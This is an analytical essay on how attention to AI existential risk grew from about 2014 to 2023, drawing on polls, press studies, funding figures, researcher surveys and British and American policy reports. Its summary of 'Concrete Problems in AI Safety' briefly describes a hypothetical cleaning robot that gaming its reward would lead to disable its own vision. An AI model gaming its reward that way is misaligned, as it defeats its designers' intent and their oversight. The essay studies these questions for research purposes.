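In the same polls, however, the share of Britons who wanted the government to have contingency plans for threats from robots or AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 43% in January 2022. YouGov noted that this was the biggest change for any threat, larger than the 11-point rise for pandemics after COVID-19. The share reached 64% by mid-2023. It grew by about 3 points a year before 2022 and about 15 points a year from then until mid-2023.

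The answers to the two questions are compatible, because someone who has to pick three causes may leave out AI if nuclear war and climate change seem worse, but still want the government to prepare for it. Before ChatGPT, many people had apparently come to see AI as a danger worth planning for, though not as one of the greatest. This gradual rise fits explanations based on technical progress or years of groundwork better than explanations based on a single event. It also counts against the claim that public attention began with ChatGPT, although most of the rise in the ranking came after its release.

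Pew Research Center's polls, which AI Impacts also lists, show a sharper break. Pew asked Americans whether the growing use of AI made them more excited or more concerned, and the share who were more concerned hardly changed between 2021 and 2022. The question covers every kind of worry, including worries about jobs and privacy.

| Question, with country and pollster | Earlier answers | Answer in 2023 |
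|---|---|---|
| Worried that AI could threaten human existence (US, Monmouth University) | 44% (2015) | 55% |
| AI among the likeliest causes of extinction (Britain, YouGov) | 5% (2016), 7% (2022) | 17% |
| Government should plan for threats from AI (Britain, YouGov) | 27% (2016), 43% (2022) | 64% |
| More concerned than excited about AI (US, Pew, from AI Impacts) | 37% (2021), 38% (2022) | 52% |

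Answers in different rows are not comparable. Monmouth's figure rose from 44% in 2015 to 55% when it repeated its poll in January 2023. In April 2023, after ChatGPT and FLI's letter calling for a pause, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Comparing YouGov's figure with Monmouth's from 2015 would misleadingly suggest that eight years of warnings had barely raised concern.

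People can also tell a pollster they are worried about AI without paying it much attention. When Rethink Priorities (2024) asked British adults to name possible causes of extinction without giving them a list, 9% mentioned AI, about half the share that had picked it from YouGov's list the year before. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) found that Americans expressed a great deal of concern about AI when asked, but fewer than 1% called it the most important political issue. Worry was still common in December 2025, when 75% of Britons told YouGov they were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity.

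### Headlines before and after ChatGPT

Researchers have measured ChatGPT's effect on the press more carefully than that of any earlier event. For *An Alien in the Newsroom*, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) collected 1,682 headlines about AI from ten newspapers in Europe and the United States, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. The number of headlines rose about fivefold, from 273 before the release to 1,409 after it. The monthly number was still growing at the end of the period, with ten times as many headlines in May 2023 as in November 2022.

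The tone changed much less. Sanguinetti and Palomo built an index of "AI anxiety" from nine features of a headline, including whether AI was performing the action, whether the verb was one normally used for humans, and whether the headline mentioned dangers such as an uprising. The average score rose by about 11%. It rose by 61% in the five regional newspapers and fell by 7% in the five national ones. Some of the regional papers had barely covered AI before. The *Münchner Merkur*, for instance, published almost 38 times as many headlines about it as in the previous six months. Scores mostly did not rise at newspapers with a longer record of covering AI.

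The index is a poor measure of concern about safety because it also goes up when a headline is easy to read or uses words like "you". So a headline about cheating at school could score higher than a sober one about extinction.

Ryazanov and colleagues looked at 5,846 whole articles from 18 popular news websites over the same twelve months. The average number of articles a month rose from 132 to 842. They used a program to find words connected with danger, such as "risk", "warn" and "weapon", in sentences about AI. The share of articles with at least one such sentence rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Together, these figures imply that a regular reader of the websites would have gone from about 50 such articles a month to about 377, more than seven times as many, mostly because the total number of articles grew.

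Two people read a sample of these danger sentences, and both found that AI was the source of the danger about twice as often after ChatGPT as before. They attributed this mostly to specific abuses, such as fraud, and to vague references to "AI risks". Ryazanov and colleagues also warn that Google, which they used to find the articles, may favour recent ones, which would exaggerate the growth. Neither study covers the period before mid-2022, so they cannot show whether *Superintelligence* or AlphaGo had a similar but smaller effect.

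Extinction is still a minor theme in press coverage of AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted news articles about the harms of AI by type and found existential risks in 6.7% of the North American articles and 9.0% of the European ones. About half dealt with risks to society. AI coverage can therefore grow a lot while articles about losing control of AI increase only a little.

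Ryazanov and colleagues also used Google Trends, which tracks how often people search for a term. Searches for "AI" rose far above the previous year's level immediately after ChatGPT's release. Their chart starts in October 2021, more than two years after OpenAI first announced GPT-2, so it does not cover any of the four events.

### Data that would settle the question

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that long-running opinion polls with comparable questions are rare for AI, and it is too late to poll the public of 2013. Newspapers and search records from that time still exist, though. A researcher could take a fixed group of newspapers from 2012 to 2023 and count the number and share of AI articles that discuss loss of control in each quarter. The search would need to include "existential threat" and "end of the human race" as well as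 "existential risk", and at least two people should read each article to confirm its subject and whether it supports or dismisses the fear.

If the share rose in the second half of 2014 and stayed up, that would suggest the book and the warnings were responsible. A rise that began only in January 2015 would suggest the Puerto Rico letter was, or at least the way the press reported it. The case for AlphaGo and GPT-2 would require an increase in articles about loss of control, not just articles about Go or fake news, in the quarters after March 2016 and February 2019. Weekly search figures could narrow the dates further, because Hawking's and Musk's warnings, the book and the letter came weeks or months apart.

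## Did researchers and money follow?

Money and careers are a stricter measure of attention than polls, because a donor who makes a grant or a student who changes subject gives something up. They are also more sensitive to small causes, because the field was so small in 2014 that one donor or a dozen new researchers could transform it.

### Spending from 2014 to 2016

Sebastian Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (AI Impacts, 2017) has the most useful estimates for these years. He added up the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. He tried to count money in the year it was spent, not the year a donor announced it. By his count, spending almost doubled in 2015 and doubled again in 2016.

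| Spending in millions of dollars | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | Rise from 2015 to 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research at universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Technical research at companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 0.90 |
| Technical research at non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 0.19 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 0.57 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
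| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 3.28 |

In 2014 MIRI and Bostrom's institute did almost all the work on AI safety. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had explicit AI safety programmes, with an average of no more than about $130,000 each.

The FLI grants cannot explain the growth in 2015, because Farquhar assumed the recipients spent none of the money before 2016. Non-profits, mainly MIRI, accounted for $0.70 million of that year's rise, and companies for the same amount. He estimated company spending very loosely, at $300,000 per researcher, so the companies' $0.70 million represents little more than two full-time researchers.

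In 2016 universities accounted for 37% of the rise, companies for 27%, strategy for 17% and non-profit technical research for only 6%. FLI had awarded about $7 million in grants, and Farquhar assumed that grantees spent 37% of it that year, which would be about $2.6 million. The companies' $0.90 million share of the rise probably didn't come from these grants. The grants were large enough to pay for the remaining $2.38 million, which was nearly three-quarters of the total rise.

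The grants probably paid for less than that. Some of the money went to projects, such as one on legal liability for robots, that may have fallen outside Farquhar's definition. A more realistic estimate starts with the universities, where he thought most of the funding came through FLI. FLI's largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom's strategy centre, and 37% of it is $0.56 million, almost exactly the rise in strategy spending. Together, these suggest that the grants accounted for $1.2 million to $1.8 million, or roughly a third to a half of the year's growth. No other single cause in Farquhar's figures is as large. This supports the case for the Puerto Rico conference as a turning point, since the grant programme began there.

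There is some reason to doubt the smaller figures. Farquhar wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but his own table shows 61%. FLI funded the project that produced the estimates, and the estimates make FLI's grants look important. Farquhar counted only people who described their work as AI safety, so a university researcher who relabelled an existing project would have added to the total. Several researchers also moved from non-profits to DeepMind and OpenAI, where higher salaries increased the recorded spending without adding anyone to the field.

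The estimates also start too late to test the effect of *Superintelligence*. Farquhar described the field as growing quickly since the book's publication, but gave no figures for 2012 or 2013. If spending was already doubling every year before then, the book did not speed it up. If spending was flat, the book, the warnings of 2014 and the conference are all plausible causes of the growth in 2015.

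### Open Philanthropy and the influence of a few donors

Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety rose from $1.19 million in 2015 to $6.56 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017, and peaked at $81.7 million in 2021. The 2015 figure matches the $1,186,000 it added to FLI's grants, so its first year of spending on the subject seems to have gone entirely through the programme that came out of Puerto Rico.

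The 2016 figure happens to equal Farquhar's total for the whole field, but the two measure different things. Most of Open Philanthropy's money that year was a single $5.6 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell was setting up at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's total includes the whole grant in the year it was awarded, whereas Farquhar would have divided it among the years in which the centre spent it.

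In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, which brought the foundation's total for the year to more than six times the previous year's. Without this grant, the total would have been $13.2 million, twice the previous year's. The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on building models as well as on making them safe. Because it reflects one foundation's decision about one laboratory, it is weak evidence that donors in general had become more worried after AlphaGo.

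Grants for AI policy followed a different pattern. They grew from $0.4 million in 2018 to $1.5 million in 2020 and $3.6 million a year later. The total for 2022 was $10.3 million, and for 2023 it was $18.4 million. The fastest percentage growth came in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only a month before the end of that year, so the rise was probably not just a response to ChatGPT. These figures leave out 2019, when Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to founding the policy centre CSET, more than the grants from the other five years combined.

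ChatGPT's effect on donors is especially hard to isolate because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in the month ChatGPT was released. FTX's charitable fund had given at least $18.7 million, and perhaps $32 million, to AI safety between February and August 2022. The collapse ended this funding, and some recipients had to return their grants. Total spending in these years therefore depended partly on cryptocurrency prices, which were unrelated to donors' views of AI. But Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, was already committed before ChatGPT's release, since its technical grants peaked in 2021.

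### Counting people and events

Staff numbers should be less sensitive to a single large grant. A 2025 count put the field at about 1,100 full-time staff, with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The person who made the count had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff in 2022. On the graph of technical staff, growth looks slow from 2010 to about 2020 and fast after that. Growth in non-technical staff seems to speed up around 2023.

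The early part of the graph is unreliable because the compiler estimated how many people each organisation employed in 2025 and used that number for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind had an estimated 30 safety researchers in 2025, so the graph gives it 30 in 2010, the year it was founded. Farquhar thought it had only three or four at the end of 2016. The count for 2015 is about 50, but someone who was in the field then guessed that at most 30 people worked on existential risk from AI, and the compiler agreed that 50 was too high.

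The graph therefore mostly shows when today's larger organisations were founded. It misses the growth of existing teams and overstates the early numbers, which makes later growth look slower than it was. An earlier version assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily to its current size. That is more realistic for DeepMind, but it would still miss a burst of hiring after a particular event.

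Even with perfect data, the bend around 2020 would not necessarily be a turning point, which would have to involve a change in the growth rate. The compiler found that steady growth of 21% a year fitted the technical staff numbers best. At that rate a field doubles about every 3.6 years, so it can add 10 people in one period and 100 in a later one while the rate stays the same. Farquhar's figures show spending rising by 87% in 2015 and 100% in 2016, which suggests that the rate was much higher than 21% in those two years, although spending started from a very small base.

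A 2026 dataset lists 323 events in the field's history, including publications, grants and the founding of organisations. Excluding events that only concern money, it lists 5 for 2005 to 2012, 27 for 2013 to 2016, 33 for 2022 and 2023, and 82 from the start of 2024 to June 2026. Its compiler warns that these counts reflect how thoroughly each period was covered. The compiler could use detailed sources from the time for recent years, but relied more on later accounts for 2005 to 2015. The dataset also dates MIRI's founding to 2005, five years late.

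This problem affects the jump from 5 events to 27 less than the later increases, because coverage of both periods is thin. The jump is consistent with a change in the mid-2010s, but people who write histories of a field also tend to begin where they think the story gets interesting, which could produce the same pattern. The compiler calls January 2015 the turning point because of Nate Soares's remark about Puerto Rico, so that judgment is not independent evidence.

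### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016 Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, then at Google, and four colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". It came three months after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol and a year after FLI announced its grants, but before most of Open Philanthropy's money arrived. The paper dealt with accidents that engineers could already study in machine-learning systems, rather than with superintelligence.

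The paper describes five problems, using a cleaning robot as the example. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might turn off its own vision. They cannot check every action, so it has to learn from occasional feedback. While it experiments with new ways to clean, it should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket. What it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

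"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" begins by saying that rapid progress in machine learning had drawn attention to AI's effects on society, and it includes Go among its examples of that progress. Amodei and his colleagues cited Bostrom for the extreme scenarios in the public debate, but thought researchers could discuss accidents productively without them. They also mentioned the 2015 open letter as an earlier call for work on safety. Their explanation gives most weight to technical progress. However, introductions to technical papers are written for sceptical colleagues and may leave out what first made the researchers worry.

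The paper continued the approach of the document attached to the FLI letter, which had used a robot vacuum cleaner as an example. The paper gave machine-learning researchers problems they could test in ordinary experiments. According to AI Impacts, MIRI's more mathematical research programme was still the largest coherent one at the start of 2017. Farquhar wanted more academics to develop the new agenda.

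Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a line of work from this period, later became a standard industrial technique. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. A search for papers on the method found 25 from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025. Most of this growth probably reflects the method's usefulness for building chatbots, so a steep rise in papers on a safety topic doesn't necessarily mean that more researchers are worried about safety.

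### How AI researchers' views changed

By the spring of 2016 even critics of *Superintelligence* were using its terms. In March, on behalf of Oren Etzioni, one of those critics, AAAI sent 193 of its fellows a one-question survey about when they thought superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it, would arrive (AI Impacts, *Etzioni 2016 survey*).

A better record of opinion comes from four surveys of people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. All four included a question about whether society should prioritize AI safety research more or less than it then did. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers the first, which ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016. The later three are in Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues' *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and Grace, Stewart and colleagues' *Thousands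 of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

| When researchers answered | Number who took part | Want more priority for safety research | Typical (median) estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May and June 2016 | 352 | 48% | 5% |
| September and October 2019 | 524 | 68% (different definition) | 2% (similar question) |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 69% | 5% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 70% | 5% |

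Support for safety research rose by about 20 points between 2016 and 2022. Most of the shift came from people who had been neutral. The share who thought the existing priority was about right fell from 38% to 20%, and the share who wanted much more priority rose from 14% to 33%. Opposition hardly changed. Respondents were comparing with the level at the time, so support grew even though the field received far more money in 2022 than in 2016.

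The first survey began seven weeks after AlphaGo's match ended and was in its last days when "Concrete Problems" appeared. Already, 48% of the researchers wanted more safety research. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) notes a perception at the time that AI risk had become a mainstream concern among researchers, and treats the result as confirmation that support was widespread. But nobody had asked the same question in 2013. The book, the letter and AlphaGo may together have raised support from a low level, or it may have been close to 48% all along.

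The 2019 survey is an uncertain guide to when the later rise happened because its wording had changed. With the same wording, its result would mean that most researchers who changed their minds had done so by the time of the survey, when OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages and GPT-3 did not yet exist. Zhang and colleagues described safety more broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, and they warn that this may account for some of the difference from 2016. Grace and colleagues later found that adding an example about bias to the original definition made no significant difference, but that was a much smaller change.

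ChatGPT had surprisingly little effect on researchers' support for prioritising safety. Support rose by only one point between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, even though the public discovered chatbots and leading researchers signed the statement on extinction during that time. By then, researchers' combined forecast gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The same forecast had moved by just one year between 2016 and 2022. Expecting advanced AI sooner evidently did not make many more researchers want to prioritise safety, perhaps because most already did.

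Support for safety research also did not depend on growing alarm. Researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The share who put the chance at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38% after ChatGPT, although answers to two questions directly about extinction barely changed. Researchers came to see safety as worthwhile work without first having to believe in doom, as the Puerto Rico organisers had hoped. The same pattern would be expected if researchers simply wanted more reliable products.

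That second explanation is possible because the definition of safety research included work on making algorithms easier to understand and on getting the most public benefit from AI, as well as on existential risk. A more specific question covered Stuart Russell's version of the alignment problem, in which a machine may give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. In 2016, about a third of respondents thought this problem at least as valuable to work on as others in the field. By 2022, AI Impacts found that 60% did. Concern about alignment itself had therefore grown before ChatGPT.

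The surveys reached different people each time, so they don't measure how many individuals changed their minds. AI Impacts contacted 1,634 conference authors in 2016 and about 4,271 in 2022, after many newcomers had joined the field. In 2022, researchers with five years' experience or less were more worried than those with more experience. Some of the rise may have come from students who entered the field already thinking of safety as a normal topic. If so, the events of 2014 to 2016 could have had a delayed effect through teaching and reading, without changing the minds of many established researchers.

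In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 59% of researchers agreed that institutions should discuss the ethical implications of work before publishing it, and only 22% thought researchers must always share the trained model. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 was therefore less at odds with what researchers generally thought than the angry reaction in February suggested. Without an earlier survey, though, there is no way to tell whether GPT-2 had changed their views.

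### Who had heard the arguments

Researchers could support safety research without knowing much about it. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of whom had submitted work to one of two leading conferences. Of the 97, 76% had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. By then the Puerto Rico letter was seven years old, and leading laboratories had alignment teams. If the Puerto Rico conference changed the research field, it had still not made most ordinary researchers aware of alignment.

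Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, found that people who had heard of safety or alignment were slightly more likely to accept the arguments for AI risk. The causation could run either way, since people who find an argument plausible are more likely to read about it. Believing that general AI would ever arrive mattered more, and seemed close to a requirement for taking the risk seriously. This supports the view that technical progress prepared people to listen.

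The interviews themselves had a surprisingly large effect. Gates contacted 86 of the researchers five to six months later, and 82 replied. Of those followed up, 51% said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Some may have overstated the effect out of politeness to someone who had spent an hour with them. But if one conversation could do this in 2022, many researchers had been open to the arguments for years and had never encountered them, despite a best-selling book and thousands of headlines.

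Few of them were ready to change careers. Of the 55 who discussed whether they would work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested, and almost all of those first wanted to learn more or to have a more specific research question. Gates concluded that problems close to their existing work were more useful for recruiting them than general philosophical ideas. "Concrete Problems" and the document attached to the FLI letter had both tried to supply such problems, so they may have brought in more researchers than their modest publicity suggests.

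In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024. Asked for the one thing that worried them most, only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment or control, while about 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the 2023 AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as forecasters and asking them for a probability of extinction. They argue that this reveals little about how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are, and leaves no room for other ways of describing the risks.

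Their own question may understate concern about extinction, because someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe may still be more worried about fraud, which is already happening. British polls showed the same gap between worries people name unprompted and those they pick from a list. Still, the low figure suggests that ten years of warnings had not made loss of control the main concern of many AI researchers.

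Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, put the question more directly to 111 experts. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstated those risks. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew it only by name. The sample is small, and only about 10% of those he emailed replied. It also includes safety researchers from a fellowship, so the true level of familiarity may be lower. His figures on instrumental convergence, Bostrom's thesis about shared intermediate goals, are inconsistent. He reports in one place that 21% of the experts had heard of it, but his table implies that at least 37% had.

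### What brought people into safety research

People who chose careers in AI safety provide better evidence about recruitment than the average AI researcher does. Interviewers asked eleven of them how they had entered the field. Three said that *Superintelligence* was particularly important to their decision, and three said the same of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people in effective altruism.

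Alex Turner read *Superintelligence* in 2017, while working on a doctorate in AI, and changed both his research topic and his supervisor. Stephen Casper moved from biology to statistics and machine learning after reading it. Scott Emmons, who had a general interest in research, settled on AI safety because of the book and material from 80,000 Hours. Changing a doctorate is disruptive, so these are strong cases of the book influencing individual careers.

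They also show that its influence was slow. Turner read *Superintelligence* three years after it came out, so a graph of new researchers by quarter would not show that a 2014 book had recruited him. He had already read the Harry Potter fan fiction through which Yudkowsky introduced many readers to his ideas about reasoning. All eleven people knew about effective altruism or the related rationalist community, and most were active in at least one. The book often seems to have reached people through these networks, which supports the explanation based on years of groundwork.

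Others took different routes. Justin Shovelain had been reading about AI safety on a mailing list since about 2003. An article on the blog *Wait But Why* convinced Ondrej Bajgar that AI was important, but he began to worry only later, when he attended large AI conferences and saw the field moving quickly with little thought for the long term. John Wentworth left a start-up in 2018 and found that new work on the theory of agents closely resembled his own. Summaries of ten of the careers do not mention the Puerto Rico conference, AlphaGo or GPT-2 as a reason for joining.

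The sample is far too small to rank the candidates. Even if the eleven researchers had been chosen at random, three out of eleven would be consistent with the book having mattered to anywhere from about 6% to 61% of safety researchers. They were not chosen at random, and nobody interviewed people who read *Superintelligence* and did something else. An event like the Puerto Rico conference could also have created jobs and grants that these researchers later received, without any of them thinking of it as an influence.

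### Records that would date the change

Most of the missing evidence on money probably still exists. Annual accounts from MIRI, Bostrom's institute and the other early groups would extend Farquhar's series back to 2010. If growth was slow until 2014 and donations jumped that autumn, the book and the warnings would be the better explanation. If donations jumped only after January 2015, the conference would be the better explanation, and if budgets had been doubling since 2011, none of these events would have changed the trend. Companies could provide quarterly headcounts for their safety teams, which would replace the guess of $300,000 per researcher.

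The most useful data on researchers would come from surveying the same people over time. In 2022 AI Impacts also contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 surveys so that it could compare their answers. Comparing the change in their support for safety research with the change across the field would show whether established researchers had changed their minds or newcomers had produced the rise.

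Applications to early training programmes, such as MIRI's summer fellowships and internships at Russell's centre, could show what drew people in, because applicants wrote them before hindsight could change their accounts. A researcher could take a random sample of applications from each year, including rejected ones, and record which books, events and technical results the applicants mentioned. Many mentions of AlphaGo in 2017 applications, or of GPT-2 in 2020 applications, would be much better evidence of those events' influence than what their admirers have written since.

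## Did governments respond?

On 12 October 2016, the White House and a British House of Commons committee each published a report on AI. Both had heard from people worried about superintelligence, but they focused mostly on nearer-term problems.

### The White House report of 2016

The White House science office announced its work on AI in May 2016, two months after AlphaGo's match in Seoul. It helped run five public workshops, which more than 2,000 people attended, and received 161 responses to a request for comments. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) described an intelligence explosion and the fear that people might lose control or even die out, but concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It also agreed with private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away.

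The council argued that for now the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified. It should address the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, and fund research on longer-term capabilities. This argument works well for research, because engineers who learn to make today's systems predictable will probably learn something useful about later ones. It works less well for measures that only an extreme danger would justify, such as limits on training the largest systems.

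The 2015 open letter had not asked for such measures either. The council recommended long-term research and a mature field of "AI safety engineering", which was close to what the letter's signatories had wanted. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the result very promising. But Hibbard's *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016) objected to a passage comparing AI's promise with that of mobile computing. Hibbard suspected that the officials knew this was an understatement but did not want to alarm the public.

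The report barely mentions the four candidates. Its short history of AI includes the computers that won at chess in 1997 and later at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but not AlphaGo. The council mentioned the Puerto Rico conference alongside the 2009 AAAI panel, as an attempt to forecast the field. It cited Bostrom for a survey of experts and did not mention his book. The "recent pronouncements from some influential industry leaders", whom the council did not name, probably include the 2014 warnings. The council dated the current enthusiasm to about 2010 and credited more data, better methods and faster computers. As an example, it gave an image recognition test on which the best program's error rate had fallen from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015. This supports the view that technical progress drew officials' attention.

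The council gave "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" far more space than any of the four possible turning points. It quoted the paper's five problems at length, and Dario Amodei, the first author, spoke at a workshop on safety and control in Pittsburgh the same month the paper came out. The paper was technical and used a cleaning robot as its example, so officials could use it without taking a position on superintelligence.

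The council's one recommendation directly relevant to general AI was that officials watch for milestones and report them to senior leaders. It asked researchers what to look for, and they suggested a robot that could do all routine housework as well as a person, a single method that replaced several specialised ones, and a program that could apply what it had learned to new tasks. The council noted that monitoring would become harder if competition made companies more secretive. The administration had only three months left, so it had little time to act on any of this.

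### The British committees

The Commons inquiry opened on 22 March 2016, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* (2016). AlphaGo's match had ended a week earlier, and the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) calls the victory a watershed moment for AI. But the members said they started the inquiry because they had asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy and it had been unable to produce one.

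AlphaGo was more useful to the committee as an illustration. The members pointed out that the program could not explain its famous 37th move. Owen Cotton-Barratt, from Bostrom's institute, which was concerned with long-term risk, told them that nobody really knew how the machine was better than the best human player. The committee argued that this did not matter in a board game but would matter a great deal in medicine. His comment thus helped make AlphaGo an argument for transparency, which many people with no interest in superintelligence already wanted.

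Just before turning to robots, the members also quoted the 2014 article in which Hawking and his colleagues wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be humanity's worst mistake ever.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) lists a joint submission from Bostrom's institute, CSER, FLI and the Global Priorities Project. They suggested a commission like the one Mary Warnock led in the 1980s on the ethics of in vitro fertilisation. The committee recommended a standing commission on AI, but the innovation foundation Nesta had proposed something similar that February, so the four groups cannot take all the credit. The committee's summary stressed bias, transparency and checks that systems work as intended, which were mostly not the groups' main concern.

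The House of Lords appointed a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in June 2017 to study AI's economic, ethical and social effects. The committee published its report, *AI in the UK* (2018), the following April. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) quotes the report's summary, in which the committee wrote that it had discussed superintelligent machines but thought the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". The committee was aware of the subject, since researchers at CSER had sent it evidence. UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018) presented the main recommendation as putting ethics at the centre of AI's development.

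A committee member later began a PoliticsHome article, *The future of Artificial Intelligence*, with Musk's view that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons, then explained that the committee had "looked beyond the eye-catching predictions". Musk's 2014 remark was still well known in Parliament four years later, but the member used it as an example of the exaggeration that a sensible committee should avoid.

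In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, the British government wrote that it took the long-term risk of non-aligned general AI seriously. The statement was brief and the strategy was mostly about growth, but the government had adopted the vocabulary of alignment more than a year before ChatGPT.

### Events in 63 American documents

Two reports from one day in 2016 may not be typical. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, examined 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the American government had listed on its website as important to AI strategy. He labelled each relevant paragraph in the roughly 2,300 pages with the problems, solutions and events it mentioned. He also adjusted the totals so that one long document could not outweigh several short ones.

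Schiff used a looser definition of a focusing event than Birkland's. His "traditional" events included technical advances, games, military developments and expert warnings, while his "transformative" events were protests, scandals and disasters. Forty documents mentioned at least one traditional event, but only ten mentioned a transformative one. Nearly 96% of the 274 mentions were of traditional events. Officials paid attention to events, but rarely to those in which AI had hurt someone or provoked a protest.

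These categories do not distinguish AlphaGo from the 2014 warnings, because a victory at Go and a warning by Hawking both count as traditional. But Schiff reports that the concerns of Hawking and Musk were "hardly present". He also quotes a typical 2019 passage from an intelligence office that gives Go as an example of AI outperforming people. The officials who wrote it treated the result as an achievement and drew no lesson about control.

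General AI came up fewer than 63 times in all the documents, or less than once per document on average, so Schiff left it out of his ranking of problems. The most common problem was the risk of missing out on AI's benefits. Ethics appeared in 57 documents, almost as many as innovation, but it was the main theme of only 12, compared with 40 for innovation. Officials often raised ethical concerns in an introduction and then proposed little to address them.

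Schiff did all the labelling himself, so we can't tell how often a second reader would have agreed. Most of the documents came from the executive branch, and he left out hearings and private meetings. He also generally skipped footnotes, so he could have missed some of the influence of safety researchers. Bostrom's name, for example, appears only in the notes and references of the 2016 White House report.

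### Does Congress follow the public?

Politicians might have ignored superintelligence because voters were not asking about it. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) used Twitter posts from 2017 to 2019 to test whether public attention leads political attention. He collected 4.9 million public posts with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress. He then used keyword lists to find posts about innovation, ethics or international competition.

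His first method compared the two groups within the same week:

posts by Congress = constant + b × public posts + error

The number b measures how closely Congress's posting about AI rises and falls with the public's. Both groups posted more about AI over time, and two rising trends can look related even if neither affects the other. Schiff therefore used ARIMA, a method that accounts for trends and for errors that carry over from one week to the next. The table gives the change in Congress's weekly posts when public attention was one standard deviation higher, roughly the difference between an average week and a busy one.

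| Subject of the posts | Usual number by Congress each week | Extra posts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22% |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20% |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13% (could be chance) |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 4% (could be chance) |

In the other direction, a busier week in Congress was associated with only 2% more public posts. Schiff's second method predicted each group's posts from what the public, Congress and *The New York Times* had published in the previous two weeks. Public attention explained 9% to 10% of the variation in Congress's attention, but Congress again had no comparable influence on the public.

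The public therefore seems to lead Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but not clearly on ethics. But people who use the hashtag #AI are probably keener on the technology than most voters. A news story could also have prompted both groups to post, with politicians reacting a few days later. Since Congress posted about ethics only twice a week on average, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

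Congress became more interested in ethics anyway. The subject grew from almost none of its AI posts in early 2017 to about half by the end of 2019. Ethics here included bias, inequality and human rights as well as safety, so the increase is not evidence of concern about loss of control. Schiff mentions "AI safety" as a separate theme only when describing later developments, such as the safety institutes and summits.

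### Rivalry with China

The share of Congress's AI posts about competition with other countries grew from almost zero to about a quarter over the same three years. China had published its national AI plan in July 2017, and in August 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, with Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt as chairman. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the age of AI. It wanted the government to double its non-military spending on AI research every year, to $32 billion by 2026.

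The commission did discuss safety, but mostly in terms of whether soldiers and officials could rely on their systems. It called for better testing and a public commitment that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It also wanted talks with China and Russia about how automated systems might escalate a crisis. These are serious dangers, but the commission also proposed developing AI faster as a remedy for falling behind China.

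If AlphaGo made AI a higher priority in China, it may have helped do the same in the United States. But China's investment and growing military power would have worried American officials even without AlphaGo. At most, AlphaGo indirectly increased American attention to AI as a source of national power.

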